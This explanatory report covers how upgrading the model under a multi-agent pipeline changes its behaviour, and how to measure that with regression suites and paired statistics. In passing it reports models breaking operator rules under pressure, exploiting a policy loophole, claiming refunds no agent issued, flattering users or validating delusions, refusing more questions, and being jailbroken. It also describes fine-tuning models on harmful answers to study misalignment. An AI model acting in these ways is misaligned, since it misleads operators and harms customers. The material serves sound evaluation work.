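# How the behavior of a deployed multi-agent AI pipeline changes when its underlying model is upgraded

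## What a deployed multi-agent pipeline is made of, and what an upgrade replaces

A multi-agent pipeline is a system of agents, each with its own role and running on a language model, that pass work to one another to complete a task. A model upgrade replaces that language model with a newer version or a different model, while the operator (the company or team that runs the pipeline) keeps the rest of the system. Operators usually hope an upgrade will improve the service without otherwise changing it, but this does not always happen. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of software-engineering agents described systems that got worse, or better, after a provider changed the model, although their own code, prompts and tools had stayed the same. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes a deployed system where newer models could break the workflow, so the team kept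 the old model running alongside the new one.

### A pipeline that handles refunds

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that their headphones arrived broken and asks for $80 back. Four agents handle the request. A planner reads the message and splits the job into steps. A researcher looks up the order and the shop's refund policy. A writer drafts a reply and proposes an amount. A checker compares the draft with the policy and then pays the refund, returns the draft to the writer, or passes the case to a human employee. The task is ordinary, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar one, in which a support agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund below a fixed cap and send a confirmation.

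The model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. All four agents in the shop may run on the same model, in which case the planner differs from the checker only in the prompt, tools and material the shop gives it.

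An agent uses tool calls to reach anything outside its own text. The researcher agent can't open the order database itself, so its model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and an order number. Ordinary code then runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt. That code is part of the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, controls its tools and decides what happens next. Hugging Face separates "scaffolding" (the instructions, tool descriptions and output format) from the "harness" (the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop), but Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. This report uses "scaffold" for both parts, since an operator normally keeps both when the model changes.

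An agent's short-term memory is whatever is in the prompt during one run, such as the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Its long-term memory is stored in files or a database outside the model, and the scaffold fetches the parts that seem relevant, such as a note that this customer has already claimed two refunds this year. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, point out that this store can grow for months or years while the models using it are replaced much sooner, so a new model often inherits notes that an older one wrote.

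The agents also send one another messages. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline as a directed graph in which each node is a module that calls a model and each edge carries one module's output to the next. (These graphs contain no loops, so they don't quite cover a checker that can return a draft.) One of the paper's experiments shows why it matters which model runs at each node. The first module had to find a numbered question in a table of 200 entries, and the second had to answer it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right question every time but then treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro made no arithmetic mistakes but picked the wrong questions. Either model alone did badly on the whole task, but using each for the step it did well gave a perfect score. Both models are long out of date and the task is artificial,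 but an upgrade may likewise improve the researcher and harm the checker.

An upgrade doesn't have to change every agent's model, either. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 59% of the deployed agents in its survey combined more than one model, in some cases to send simple subtasks to cheaper ones. The shop might replace only the writer's model and keep the other three agents on their current models.

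### The notation (M, Σ, P)

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, give a compact way to write down what changes and what stays. An agent is a triple

$$A = (M, \Sigma, P)$$

where $M$ is the model, $\Sigma$ is the external state and $P$ is the interaction protocol. External state means everything the operator keeps outside the model: role descriptions, standing rules, stated goals, memory. The protocol covers the task specification, the format of the prompt and the way it frames the situation. An upgrade replaces $M$ with $M'$ and holds the other two fixed, which yields $A' = (M', \Sigma, P)$.

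For the shop's checker, $\Sigma$ contains its job description, the refund rules and its notes on past cases. $P$ contains the template that presents a draft for review and the required format for the verdict. The scaffold's code combines both into a prompt.

Kang and colleagues defined and tested this for one agent at a time. The shop has four such triples joined by messages, so the writer's prompt includes whatever the researcher sent. Even if the operator keeps the writer's template identical, the writer will receive different text after the upgrade, because the researcher has a new model too. Holding $P$ fixed in a pipeline therefore fixes the form of each agent's input, but the content can still change.

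Providers also don't always let an operator hold $P$ and the scaffold fixed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature (a setting that controls how random each word choice is) and supports tool calls through only one of the company's two main text interfaces. A scaffold that sets a custom temperature or makes tool calls through the other interface must be edited before it will run with the new model. If the pipeline then behaves differently, the cause could be the new model or the edits.

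### Performing well and behaving the same

Kang and colleagues distinguish three claims: that the new model performs well, that the external state improves the agent's performance, and that the agent's behavior is preserved. An operator can check the first by testing the new model alone, and the second by running one model with and without its files. Checking the third requires both the old system and the new one, because preservation is a relation between them. Behavior can change even when the first two claims hold, so evidence that the new model performs well is not evidence that the agent's behavior is preserved.

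Suppose the shop keeps 100 past cases with known correct outcomes. The old model handled 90 of them correctly and the new one handles 93, so the new model performs better. But the total could have risen because the new model fixed nine of the ten old failures and broke six cases that the old model handled correctly. Those six are called regressions. Behavior can also change without any regressions. If policy allows either cash or store credit, and the new writer offers credit where the old one offered cash, customers will notice the change even though every case still counts as correct.

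A new model may behave differently because it is more capable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to the customer's advantage. The test scored this as a failure, but Anthropic considered it a better solution for the user. An airline might disagree. The policy's author had presumably relied, without realizing it, on agents not noticing the loophole.

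Preserving a pipeline's behavior through an upgrade is also not always desirable, because it can mean preserving errors, such as refusing valid claims.

### Which model is running, and why operators change it

An operator who wants to compare old with new has to know when the model changed, which isn't always clear from the model's name. Providers serve fixed versions, called snapshots, each under its own identifier. They also offer aliases, general names that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the user changing anything. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. If the shop had built its pipeline on that alias, the pipeline would have gone through three upgrades in under four months without anyone there editing it. Google swaps the model behind names such as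 `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

Snapshot names traditionally included a date, but a name without one no longer reliably indicates an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but the similarly named `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behavior consistent, and lists a single undated name.

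Even a snapshot does not keep every part of the service constant. Anthropic does not alter the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) behind an existing identifier, but it warns that changes to other parts of the service, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Some differences are larger. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the shop's researcher uses one of those models to examine photos of broken headphones, its behavior may have changed that day without an upgrade.

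Operators have good reasons to upgrade despite the risk, since the new model may be more capable or cheaper. GPT-6 Sol arrived in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price OpenAI had charged for GPT-5.6 Sol since August. Goyal and Ray also list speed, safety and the amount of text a model can take in at once as reasons. Sometimes the operator has no choice, because providers retire old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records these retirements, and *When the Model Retires* (2026) traces them through the code of open-source applications. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a deployment much like the shop's, whose operator keeps a separate test baseline for each model and runs the full set of tests before any migration.

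### Behavioral drift and the noise floor

If the shop runs its 100 cases twice through the same pipeline with the same model, the two sets of results will probably differ. Models generate each token partly at random. Even at temperature zero, which should remove this randomness, small differences in how servers group requests and round off numbers can change the output. One different word early on can lead to a different tool call and then a different solution.

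The noise floor is how much results differ between two runs of an unchanged system. Behavioral drift is a change in behavior larger than the noise floor after an upgrade. Kang and colleagues, who call it "identity drift", measure the noise floor by rerunning each agent in a fresh session. They report drift between two models only when the difference exceeds the noise floor and has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

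Run-to-run variation can be large enough to hide the gains that usually justify an upgrade. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the results of running coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. With nothing changed between runs, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. An operator who tested once before an upgrade and once after could not tell a three-point improvement from chance.

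Those were single agents. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) gives a comparable figure for a pipeline that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that work after the ranking is complete and so cannot affect it. The score still differed by 1 to 2.5 points between runs on 624 patients, because each rerun drew fresh answers from the ranking agent. Both figures are specific to their tasks and models, so the shop would have to measure its own floor.

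An unchanged overall success rate can also hide many changes in individual results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of the same web-browsing agent may have nearly equal success rates but different outcomes on many individual tasks. In the shop's case, the share of correct decisions could stay the same while different customers receive them.

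### Upgrade drift and drift during long use

People also use "drift" for changes in behavior that happen without an upgrade. As a pipeline runs, its conversations get longer and its memory fills with its own earlier output, which may change its behavior. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) modeled this in 847 simulated workflows and projected a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. The projection is not based on measurements of deployed systems.

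Drift during long use builds up gradually, and clearing the accumulated material should reduce it. Upgrade drift begins on the day the model changes. If the new model itself is the cause, going back to the old snapshot should remove the drift, but clearing the memory will not. A pipeline can easily have both kinds, since an upgrade usually happens in the middle of a long deployment. A fair comparison therefore gives the old and new models identical copies of the memory as it stood on the day of the change. If the old model starts with a year of notes and the new one starts with none, the result reflects the notes as well as the model.

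### The same goals on file

An upgrade doesn't change the file containing the shop's written goals, which might be to settle complaints fairly and quickly and to guard against fraud. What could change, then?

Suppose a customer with two earlier refunds makes a third claim, sends no photo and threatens a bad review. Speed favors paying at once and fraud prevention favors waiting, while "fairly" could support either. The file does not rank these aims, so the model supplies much of the ranking. The old checker might pass the case to an employee and the new one might pay, and neither decision would contradict the written goals. Even where a rule is explicit, models may differ in how reliably they follow it. Kang and colleagues found that agents with identical files all professed strong commitment to the rules, yet some models broke them under pressure more often than others.

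Goal continuity is the degree to which a system pursues the same goals after an upgrade, judged by its actions under pressure as well as its statements. In a pipeline, the goals are spread across several agents. The shop's writer does most to satisfy the customer and its checker does most to stop fraud, so what the shop pays out depends on the balance between them. A new model that made the writer a little more persuasive and the checker a little more trusting would shift that balance, even if both agents stayed within their job descriptions. No file in $\Sigma$ records the old balance, so to detect a shift the operator would have to compare how the old and new pipelines decide the same difficult cases.

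## Regression suites and the statistics that separate a change from chance

To find out whether an upgrade has changed how the shop decides difficult refunds, an operator has to run the same cases through the old pipeline and the new one. A fixed set of test cases kept for this purpose is called a regression suite. Some of the differences in outcome between the two versions will be ordinary run-to-run variation.

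### What goes into the suite

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend drawing tests from the requests a system receives and adding hostile, unusual and high-stakes ones, which a plain sample would mostly miss. For the shop, that means many ordinary past claims, plus some forged receipts and some claims for large sums. Abbas and colleagues also advise testing each update on a second, fresh set of cases. An operator who keeps editing prompts until the new model passes the fixed suite may only have fitted the prompts to those cases.

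Each case needs a definition of a correct outcome, which is harder to write for an agent than for ordinary software. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent can answer one request in several acceptable ways, so a test can't just compare the agent's reply with a stored answer. The shop can instead test properties, such as whether the refund is no more than the customer paid. It should also check the payment records, since a reply may mention a refund that no agent issued.

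Huo and colleagues argue that tests should also cover the trajectory (the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results). Suppose the new researcher stops looking up orders and the writer takes the $80 from the customer's own message. The amount is right for every honest customer, so a check on the final refund would pass, while a check that the researcher opened the order record would fail.

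In a pipeline, the messages between agents are a natural place for such checks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression-testing agents, proposes one for two agents in sequence. Of the runs where the first agent's output is correct, the second agent should produce a correct result in at least a set share. If it doesn't, the operator knows to look at the second agent.

Checks on intermediate steps can be too strict, though. A new model may reach the right refund in fewer steps, and a test that requires the old sequence of tool calls would fail it. In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing the old and new models at equivalent checkpoints, such as when each has established the order's price, and allowing the steps between checkpoints to differ.

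Operators have no accepted standard for deciding when a suite is sufficient. According to Huo and colleagues, teams rely on their own judgment, and only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, speed and privacy.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

An operator who sees the new model's results before settling the criteria will be tempted to excuse its mistakes. Liu and colleagues propose writing an acceptance contract before anyone starts adapting the pipeline. The contract lists the tests the system must pass, the hard rules it must follow, the minimum quality it must reach and the resources it may use. If the business later changes a requirement, the operator issues a new version of the contract and reports the change separately, so that nobody mistakes looser criteria for a better pipeline.

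The contract also assigns every requirement to one of four groups. The examples below are for the shop.

| Group | What happens to the requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | It still applies as it stands | Never refund more than the customer paid |
| Transform | Its meaning stays but its form changes | Record the reason for each refund, now as an accounting code instead of a sentence |
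| Add | The new deployment brings a new obligation | Ask for a photo with every claim for a large sum |
| Retire | Someone with the authority to do so withdraws it | Send a copy of every reply to a team that no longer exists |

Without this map, a suite built on the old behavior would report the accounting codes as regressions, and a team that accidentally dropped a rule could call the loss a simplification.

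Each check then ends as PASS, FAIL, UNKNOWN (the evidence is missing or conflicting) or NOT RUN. In one of the paper's audits, a web-shopping agent made 171 attempts at 57 tasks, but usage quotas interrupted 132 of the attempts. The agent passed the main check in 27 attempts, or 16% of all attempts and 69% of those that were not interrupted. Without the last two labels, an operator could count the interruptions as failures and wrongly attribute them to a new model. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their full procedure leads to better upgrades.

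### Fourteen cases lost and twelve gained

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 200 cases. The old version passes 180 and the new one passes 178, so the totals barely differ. Matching the results case by case gives a different picture:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 166 | 14 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 8 |

The total number of passes falls by only two because the new version fixed 12 old failures while introducing 14 regressions. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect in real data. On a test of 100 customer-intent labels, one model scored 75 and another scored 79, but the second got three cases wrong that the first got right.

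McNemar's exact test, a paired test suited to pass/fail results, shows whether the 14 losses outnumber the 12 gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 174 cases on which the versions agree, since they favor neither. If the upgrade did not change the overall pass rate, each of the other 26 cases was equally likely to flip in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 12 would then occur about 85% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the new version is worse overall. The split would have to be at least 19 to 7 for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

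The paired test compares losses with gains. It would give an equally unremarkable answer for 50 losses and 50 gains, which would be a very different pipeline. To measure how much changed in either direction, Abbas and colleagues propose a drift statistic:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $g$ is the outcome a version produces for it. $D$ is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes, and the operator estimates it as the share of suite cases whose outcome changes. If $g$ records only pass or fail, the shop's estimate of $D$ is 26/200, or 13%. Abbas and colleagues mean outcomes such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorizing an action. For the shop's checker, these would be paying, returning the draft and passing the case to an employee.

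$D$ misses any change that leaves the outcome type the same. If the old checker paid $80 and the new one pays $60, both outcomes are "pay". $D$ also doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, or trivial changes from serious ones. Abbas and colleagues intend it to pick out requests that a person should inspect, but their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

$D$ also includes the noise floor. If the pipeline passes a case nine times in ten, two runs will give different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the shop also needs to count the flips between two runs of the old version.

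Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison for coding agents. They ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, an unchanged rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the scaffold while keeping the model also flipped 13%, so by this measure it had no more effect than rerunning the same setup. Swapping the model flipped 26%.

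On a larger and mostly easier set of tasks, with one model, reruns flipped only 6% to 8% of results. The 26% isn't a forecast for upgrades, since most of those swaps were between models from different companies, and successive versions of one model may well be more alike. All the runs used single agents, and a pipeline has more points at which chance can change the result, so reruns could flip more of its results.

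The shop can interpret its 26 flips by comparing them with the number that occur when it reruns the old version. If 24 cases flip between two runs of the old version, the upgrade has changed outcomes about as much as a rerun without it would have. If only six flip, the upgrade has changed many individual decisions even though the total barely moved.

The rerun still doesn't show which of the 14 losses are lasting regressions. To find out, the shop can run those cases several more times on both versions and leave out the original results, because those were used to select the cases. Liu and Han did a similar check on tasks where two models disagreed in both of two rounds, and the same model won both times on 10 of 15. When they compared two scaffolds, the same one won both times on 5 of 12 tasks, about what coin tosses would give. Some failures are worth rerunning whatever the overall statistics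 show. If the new checker pays a forged claim even once, that case is worth running 50 times on each version.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed depends on how small a change the operator wants to detect and how often it will accept a wrong conclusion. Suppose one important type of case passes 90% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

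If the shop treats the old rate $p_0 = 0.9$ as known, perhaps because it has thousands of past runs, only the new version needs testing. With $p_1 = 0.8$, the standard formula for one proportion gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 101$$

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and the 90%. If the shop has to estimate both rates from new runs, the old rate is uncertain too, and the formula in *AgentAssay* becomes

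$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2} \approx 215$$

for each version. (A common variant that pools the two rates gives 217.) That makes more than 400 runs in all, for one type of case. Bhardwaj gives a round figure of 100 runs per scenario, which is enough only when the old rate is known. Halving the fall that the shop wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

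Those formulas apply to repeated runs of one scenario. When a suite of different cases is run once on each version, the results can be compared case by case. The standard error of the difference in pass rates is then roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$, where $f$ is the share of cases that flip and $n$ is the number of cases. With 13% flips and 200 cases, it is about 2.5 percentage points. A change must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the smallest net change the shop's suite can reliably detect is about seven points. Liu and Han arrive at about five points for 445 tasks. They found that with 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would go undetected about half the time.

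Testing many scenarios separately also makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests 50 types of case at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two or three false alarms. Bhardwaj applies the Holm correction, which compares the strongest of the 50 results with a threshold of 0.1% and then relaxes the threshold step by step. This reduces false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect.

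Bhardwaj estimates that complex agent runs on the most capable models cost $5 to $15 each. At that rate, a check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000, which few teams will pay for every upgrade.

### Inconclusive results, early stopping and behavioral fingerprints

*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the evidence is too limited to pass or fail an agent. The operator sets a threshold, say an 85% pass rate, and the software calculates a 95% confidence interval from the runs so far. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above 85%, "fail" if it all lies below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. An agent that passes 45 of 50 runs has an interval from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". At the same 90% success rate, it takes about 200 runs to get a "pass".

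*AgentAssay* reports a regression between two versions only if the drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the operator chose in advance. It reports a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise, a small suite could pass a worse version because small suites rarely detect drops. Versions that pass go into deployment, those that fail don't, and a person reviews the inconclusive ones.

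The software can also save runs by testing sequentially, checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is strong enough. It keeps a score that starts at zero. If the shop is deciding between a 90% and an 80% pass rate, each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ to the score and each success subtracts 0.12, so one failure cancels about six successes. With the error rates used above, the test passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test needs roughly 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length.

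Behavioral fingerprints capture more about each run than whether it passed. *AgentAssay* reduces a trajectory to 14 numbers, which cover features such as the mix of tools used, the number of steps, the length of the output, the errors and the cost. Hotelling's $T^2$ test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions, accounting for how much the numbers normally vary and move together. In the shop, this might reveal, before any customer receives a wrong refund, that the new researcher makes half as many database queries.

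Bhardwaj evaluated the framework with 7,605 runs of five models on online-shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, for $227 in total. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100. Bhardwaj reported a statistical power of 86% for fingerprints (79% in some parts of the paper) and 0% for pass/fail tests.

These results are weaker than they look, because every agent passed every run in this comparison and Bhardwaj had not yet introduced any regressions on purpose. The pass/fail tests therefore had no drop in pass rate to detect, and 0% is the correct answer. The fingerprints did pick up differences in behavior, but the experiment can't show whether those differences should matter to an operator. The perfect pass rate also explains the savings from sequential testing, since a sequential test reaches a pass soonest when every run succeeds. The shop, with its 90% pass rate,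 should expect to save about half. Bhardwaj leaves testing systems with several interacting agents to future work.

### Calibrating a test on changes of known size

*AgentAssay*'s evaluation lacks a change that the experimenter knows is there. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) supplies one. The idea comes from laboratory scales, which a technician checks by weighing one object twice and then weighing a standard 100-gram weight.

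A null test compares a model with itself to measure the noise floor. In one such test, each model answered every question in two independent samples. The main questions tested whether the model would decline extra resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. Across 40 model configurations, two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, which matches the expected error rate of 5%.

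For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) two models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Earlier research had found that such training also makes models behave worse on unrelated subjects. Every version received the same amount of training, so only the share of harmful answers differed. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this step on and off. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

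| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a dose of 75%, the model shifted by 30 points with reasoning off, but a tester who left reasoning on would have detected no change. The model's internal activity also changed steadily with the dose, which suggests that the training had changed the model and that the reasoning step kept most of the change out of its answers. The reasoning contained about as little bad behavior as the answers, so the model wasn't writing down bad intentions and then concealing them. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has no reasoning step and shifted by 19 points at the same dose.

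Kaplan produced this drift by deliberately fine-tuning two small open models and measured it with chat questions. The experiment does not show that a provider upgrade would cause a shift of this kind or size. The lesson for testing carries over more easily. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and the shop might do so for its writer but not for its checker. The suite should run each agent with its production reasoning setting, and the shop should repeat the tests before changing that setting.

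Two of Kaplan's other methods would help any operator. The first is to state the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time. It was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points on the same kind of question for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. The second is to count each question once in these calculations, as Kaplan did, even though the models answered it in six different wordings. If the shop wrote each of its 200 cases in six wordings, it would not have 1,200 independent cases.

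The other method is to give an equivalence bound whenever a test finds no drift. This is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, and it shows how large a change the test could have missed. For the shop's 14 losses and 12 gains, the interval runs from a fall of about 5.2 points to a rise of about 3.2. The bound is therefore about 5.2 points in either direction, and the shop can claim only that its pass rate hasn't moved by more than that.

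### When an AI model does the grading

A computer can check exactly whether a refund amount is correct, but not whether a reply was fair or polite. Operators often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to assess qualities like these, but the judge also makes mistakes.

In Kaplan's experiment, the judge added fairly little noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models, so adding questions would have improved precision more than improving the judge. The judge also agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but that check was small. Kaplan labeled 20 replies, and an AI assistant labeled all 60 in the sample.

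Consistent judges can still be biased. Kaplan argues that comparing two versions largely avoids this problem, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Such a bias does cancel out, but the judge's errors also shrink the measured difference between the versions. If a judge approves 95% of correct replies and 20% of incorrect ones, a fall from 90% to 80% correct appears as a fall from 87.5% to 80% approved, and detecting it takes nearly twice as many runs.

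A bias in the judge that changes with the model is a larger danger. If the new writer's mistakes are more persuasive and the judge approves half of them, the apparent fall shrinks to 1.5 points and the shop will probably miss it. Scoring each reply several times, as Bhardwaj recommends, averages out the judge's randomness but not this bias. The shop can address the bias by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions and comparing the judge's error rates.

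Liu and colleagues warn that judges without a reference answer can score answers too high, and that a judge comparing two wrong answers will still pick one. They and Bhardwaj prefer exact checks wherever the task allows them. The judge also runs on a model that its provider may replace, so it needs the same care as the pipeline. If the operator corrects or upgrades the judge, Liu and colleagues recommend using it to rescore both the old and new versions of the pipeline, so that a change in the grading isn't mistaken for a change in the agents.

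AI models can also help people work out what has changed. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool, built at Adobe, for developers moving a prompt from one model to another. The tool shows the two models' outputs side by side and can hide pairs whose scores differ by less than a tolerance the user sets. One language model describes the differences, for example that the new outputs leave out dates, and another highlights the outputs that have the problem.

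In a study with 12 experienced prompt writers, participants found 165 planted errors with RETAIN and 86 with a spreadsheet in the same time. They found only slightly more types of error with RETAIN, an average of 2.56 compared with 2.22. Its highlighting was less dependable. In a test on artificial data, 69% of the outputs it marked had the error, but it missed 62% of the outputs that had it. A tool like this can help people decide what to look for, but counting the affected cases requires a proper check. RETAIN also compares single outputs from single prompts, so the shop would have to apply it to each agent's messages separately.

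## Measured differences between successive model versions

A new version of a model can differ from the old one in ability, in style and defaults, or in dispositions. Ability is what the model can get right. Style and defaults are how it words and formats its output, and what it does when the instructions leave a choice open. Dispositions are stable tendencies in how it acts, such as refusing some requests, giving way to a user who insists, or staying within its operator's limits.

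An operator who looks only at a new model's benchmark scores (its results on a standard set of tasks) will learn mostly about ability.

| Kind of change | Example in the shop's checker | Effect on an ordinary benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It misreads fewer receipts | The score rises |
| Style and defaults | It puts its verdict in bold type | None, or a sudden fall if the scoring program can't read the new format |
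| Disposition | It approves a doubtful claim when the customer threatens a bad review | None, unless the benchmark tests for it |

A single test can easily mix these up, as happened in the best-known comparison of two model versions.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both are long obsolete, but researchers still cite the study as evidence that a model service can change a great deal in three months. These are the results on four of its eight tasks:

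| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range (500) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Write a short program (50) | Runs as written and passes the tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Respond to a sensitive question (100) | Answers directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

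(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1.)

GPT-4 got much worse at both number tasks, while GPT-3.5 got better. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, including both corrections and new errors.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied when the same model version was run twice, which few studies did at the time. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of 1,506 opinion-survey questions in both March and June, and 27% of its answers differed between the two months. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Chance can therefore explain only a small part of the 27%.

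### Formatting, default answers and ability

The study may have measured changes in GPT-4's formatting and default answers rather than a decline in its ability at mathematics or programming. Its own results support much of this criticism.

In the programming test, the June versions wrapped their code in the punctuation that makes a chat window display it as a code block. An online judge received each reply exactly as written and rejected the extra characters as invalid code, so GPT-4's pass rate fell 42 points between March and June. When Chen and colleagues removed those characters, the pass rate was 52% in March and 70% in June, although with only 50 problems the 18-point rise could still be chance.

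The prime-number test had a different flaw. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite. The March version had done well because it followed an instruction to work step by step, and without that instruction it scored 59.6%. The June version almost never followed the instruction, and its replies averaged four characters, down from 638 in March. It may still have been able to work through the steps, but the experiment can't show whether it could.

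One of the largest changes in the study came from a trivial difference in formatting. When asked to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it capitalized the first letter of the answer, which the researchers counted as a failure.

Formatting can also create an apparent improvement. Chen and colleagues tested a standard LangChain agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. With GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Better formatting probably accounts for some of the 37-point gain, because in an example from March, GPT-4 had found the right answer but the scaffold couldn't read it in the format GPT-4 used. With GPT-3.5, the same agent's score fell by almost nine points.

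The study is weak evidence that GPT-4 lost ability, but two of its findings hold despite the criticism. If an operator's scaffold ran GPT-4's code directly, four in five of the programs that worked before the upgrade would have stopped working, whatever the cause. A small edit would have fixed this once someone had found the problem. Prompts and output formats often break in this way after an upgrade.

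Between March and June, GPT-4 also became less willing to answer some kinds of questions, a change that mathematics and programming scores would not have shown. It directly answered 21 of the sensitive questions in March and only five in June. The researchers labeled these replies by hand, so formatting can't explain the drop. GPT-3.5's direct answers rose from two to eight, which could be chance. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions directly in March and 31% in June. It also answered 97.6% of the opinion survey questions in March and 22.1% in June.

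### The same name, two months apart

The March and June versions of GPT-4 had separate identifiers, but an operator who uses an alias may not know that the model behind it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT.

In each 20-turn test conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was slipping into a conspiracy theory, a manic episode or a pseudoscientific project. A third model graded every reply for four helpful behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its conversations in early October.

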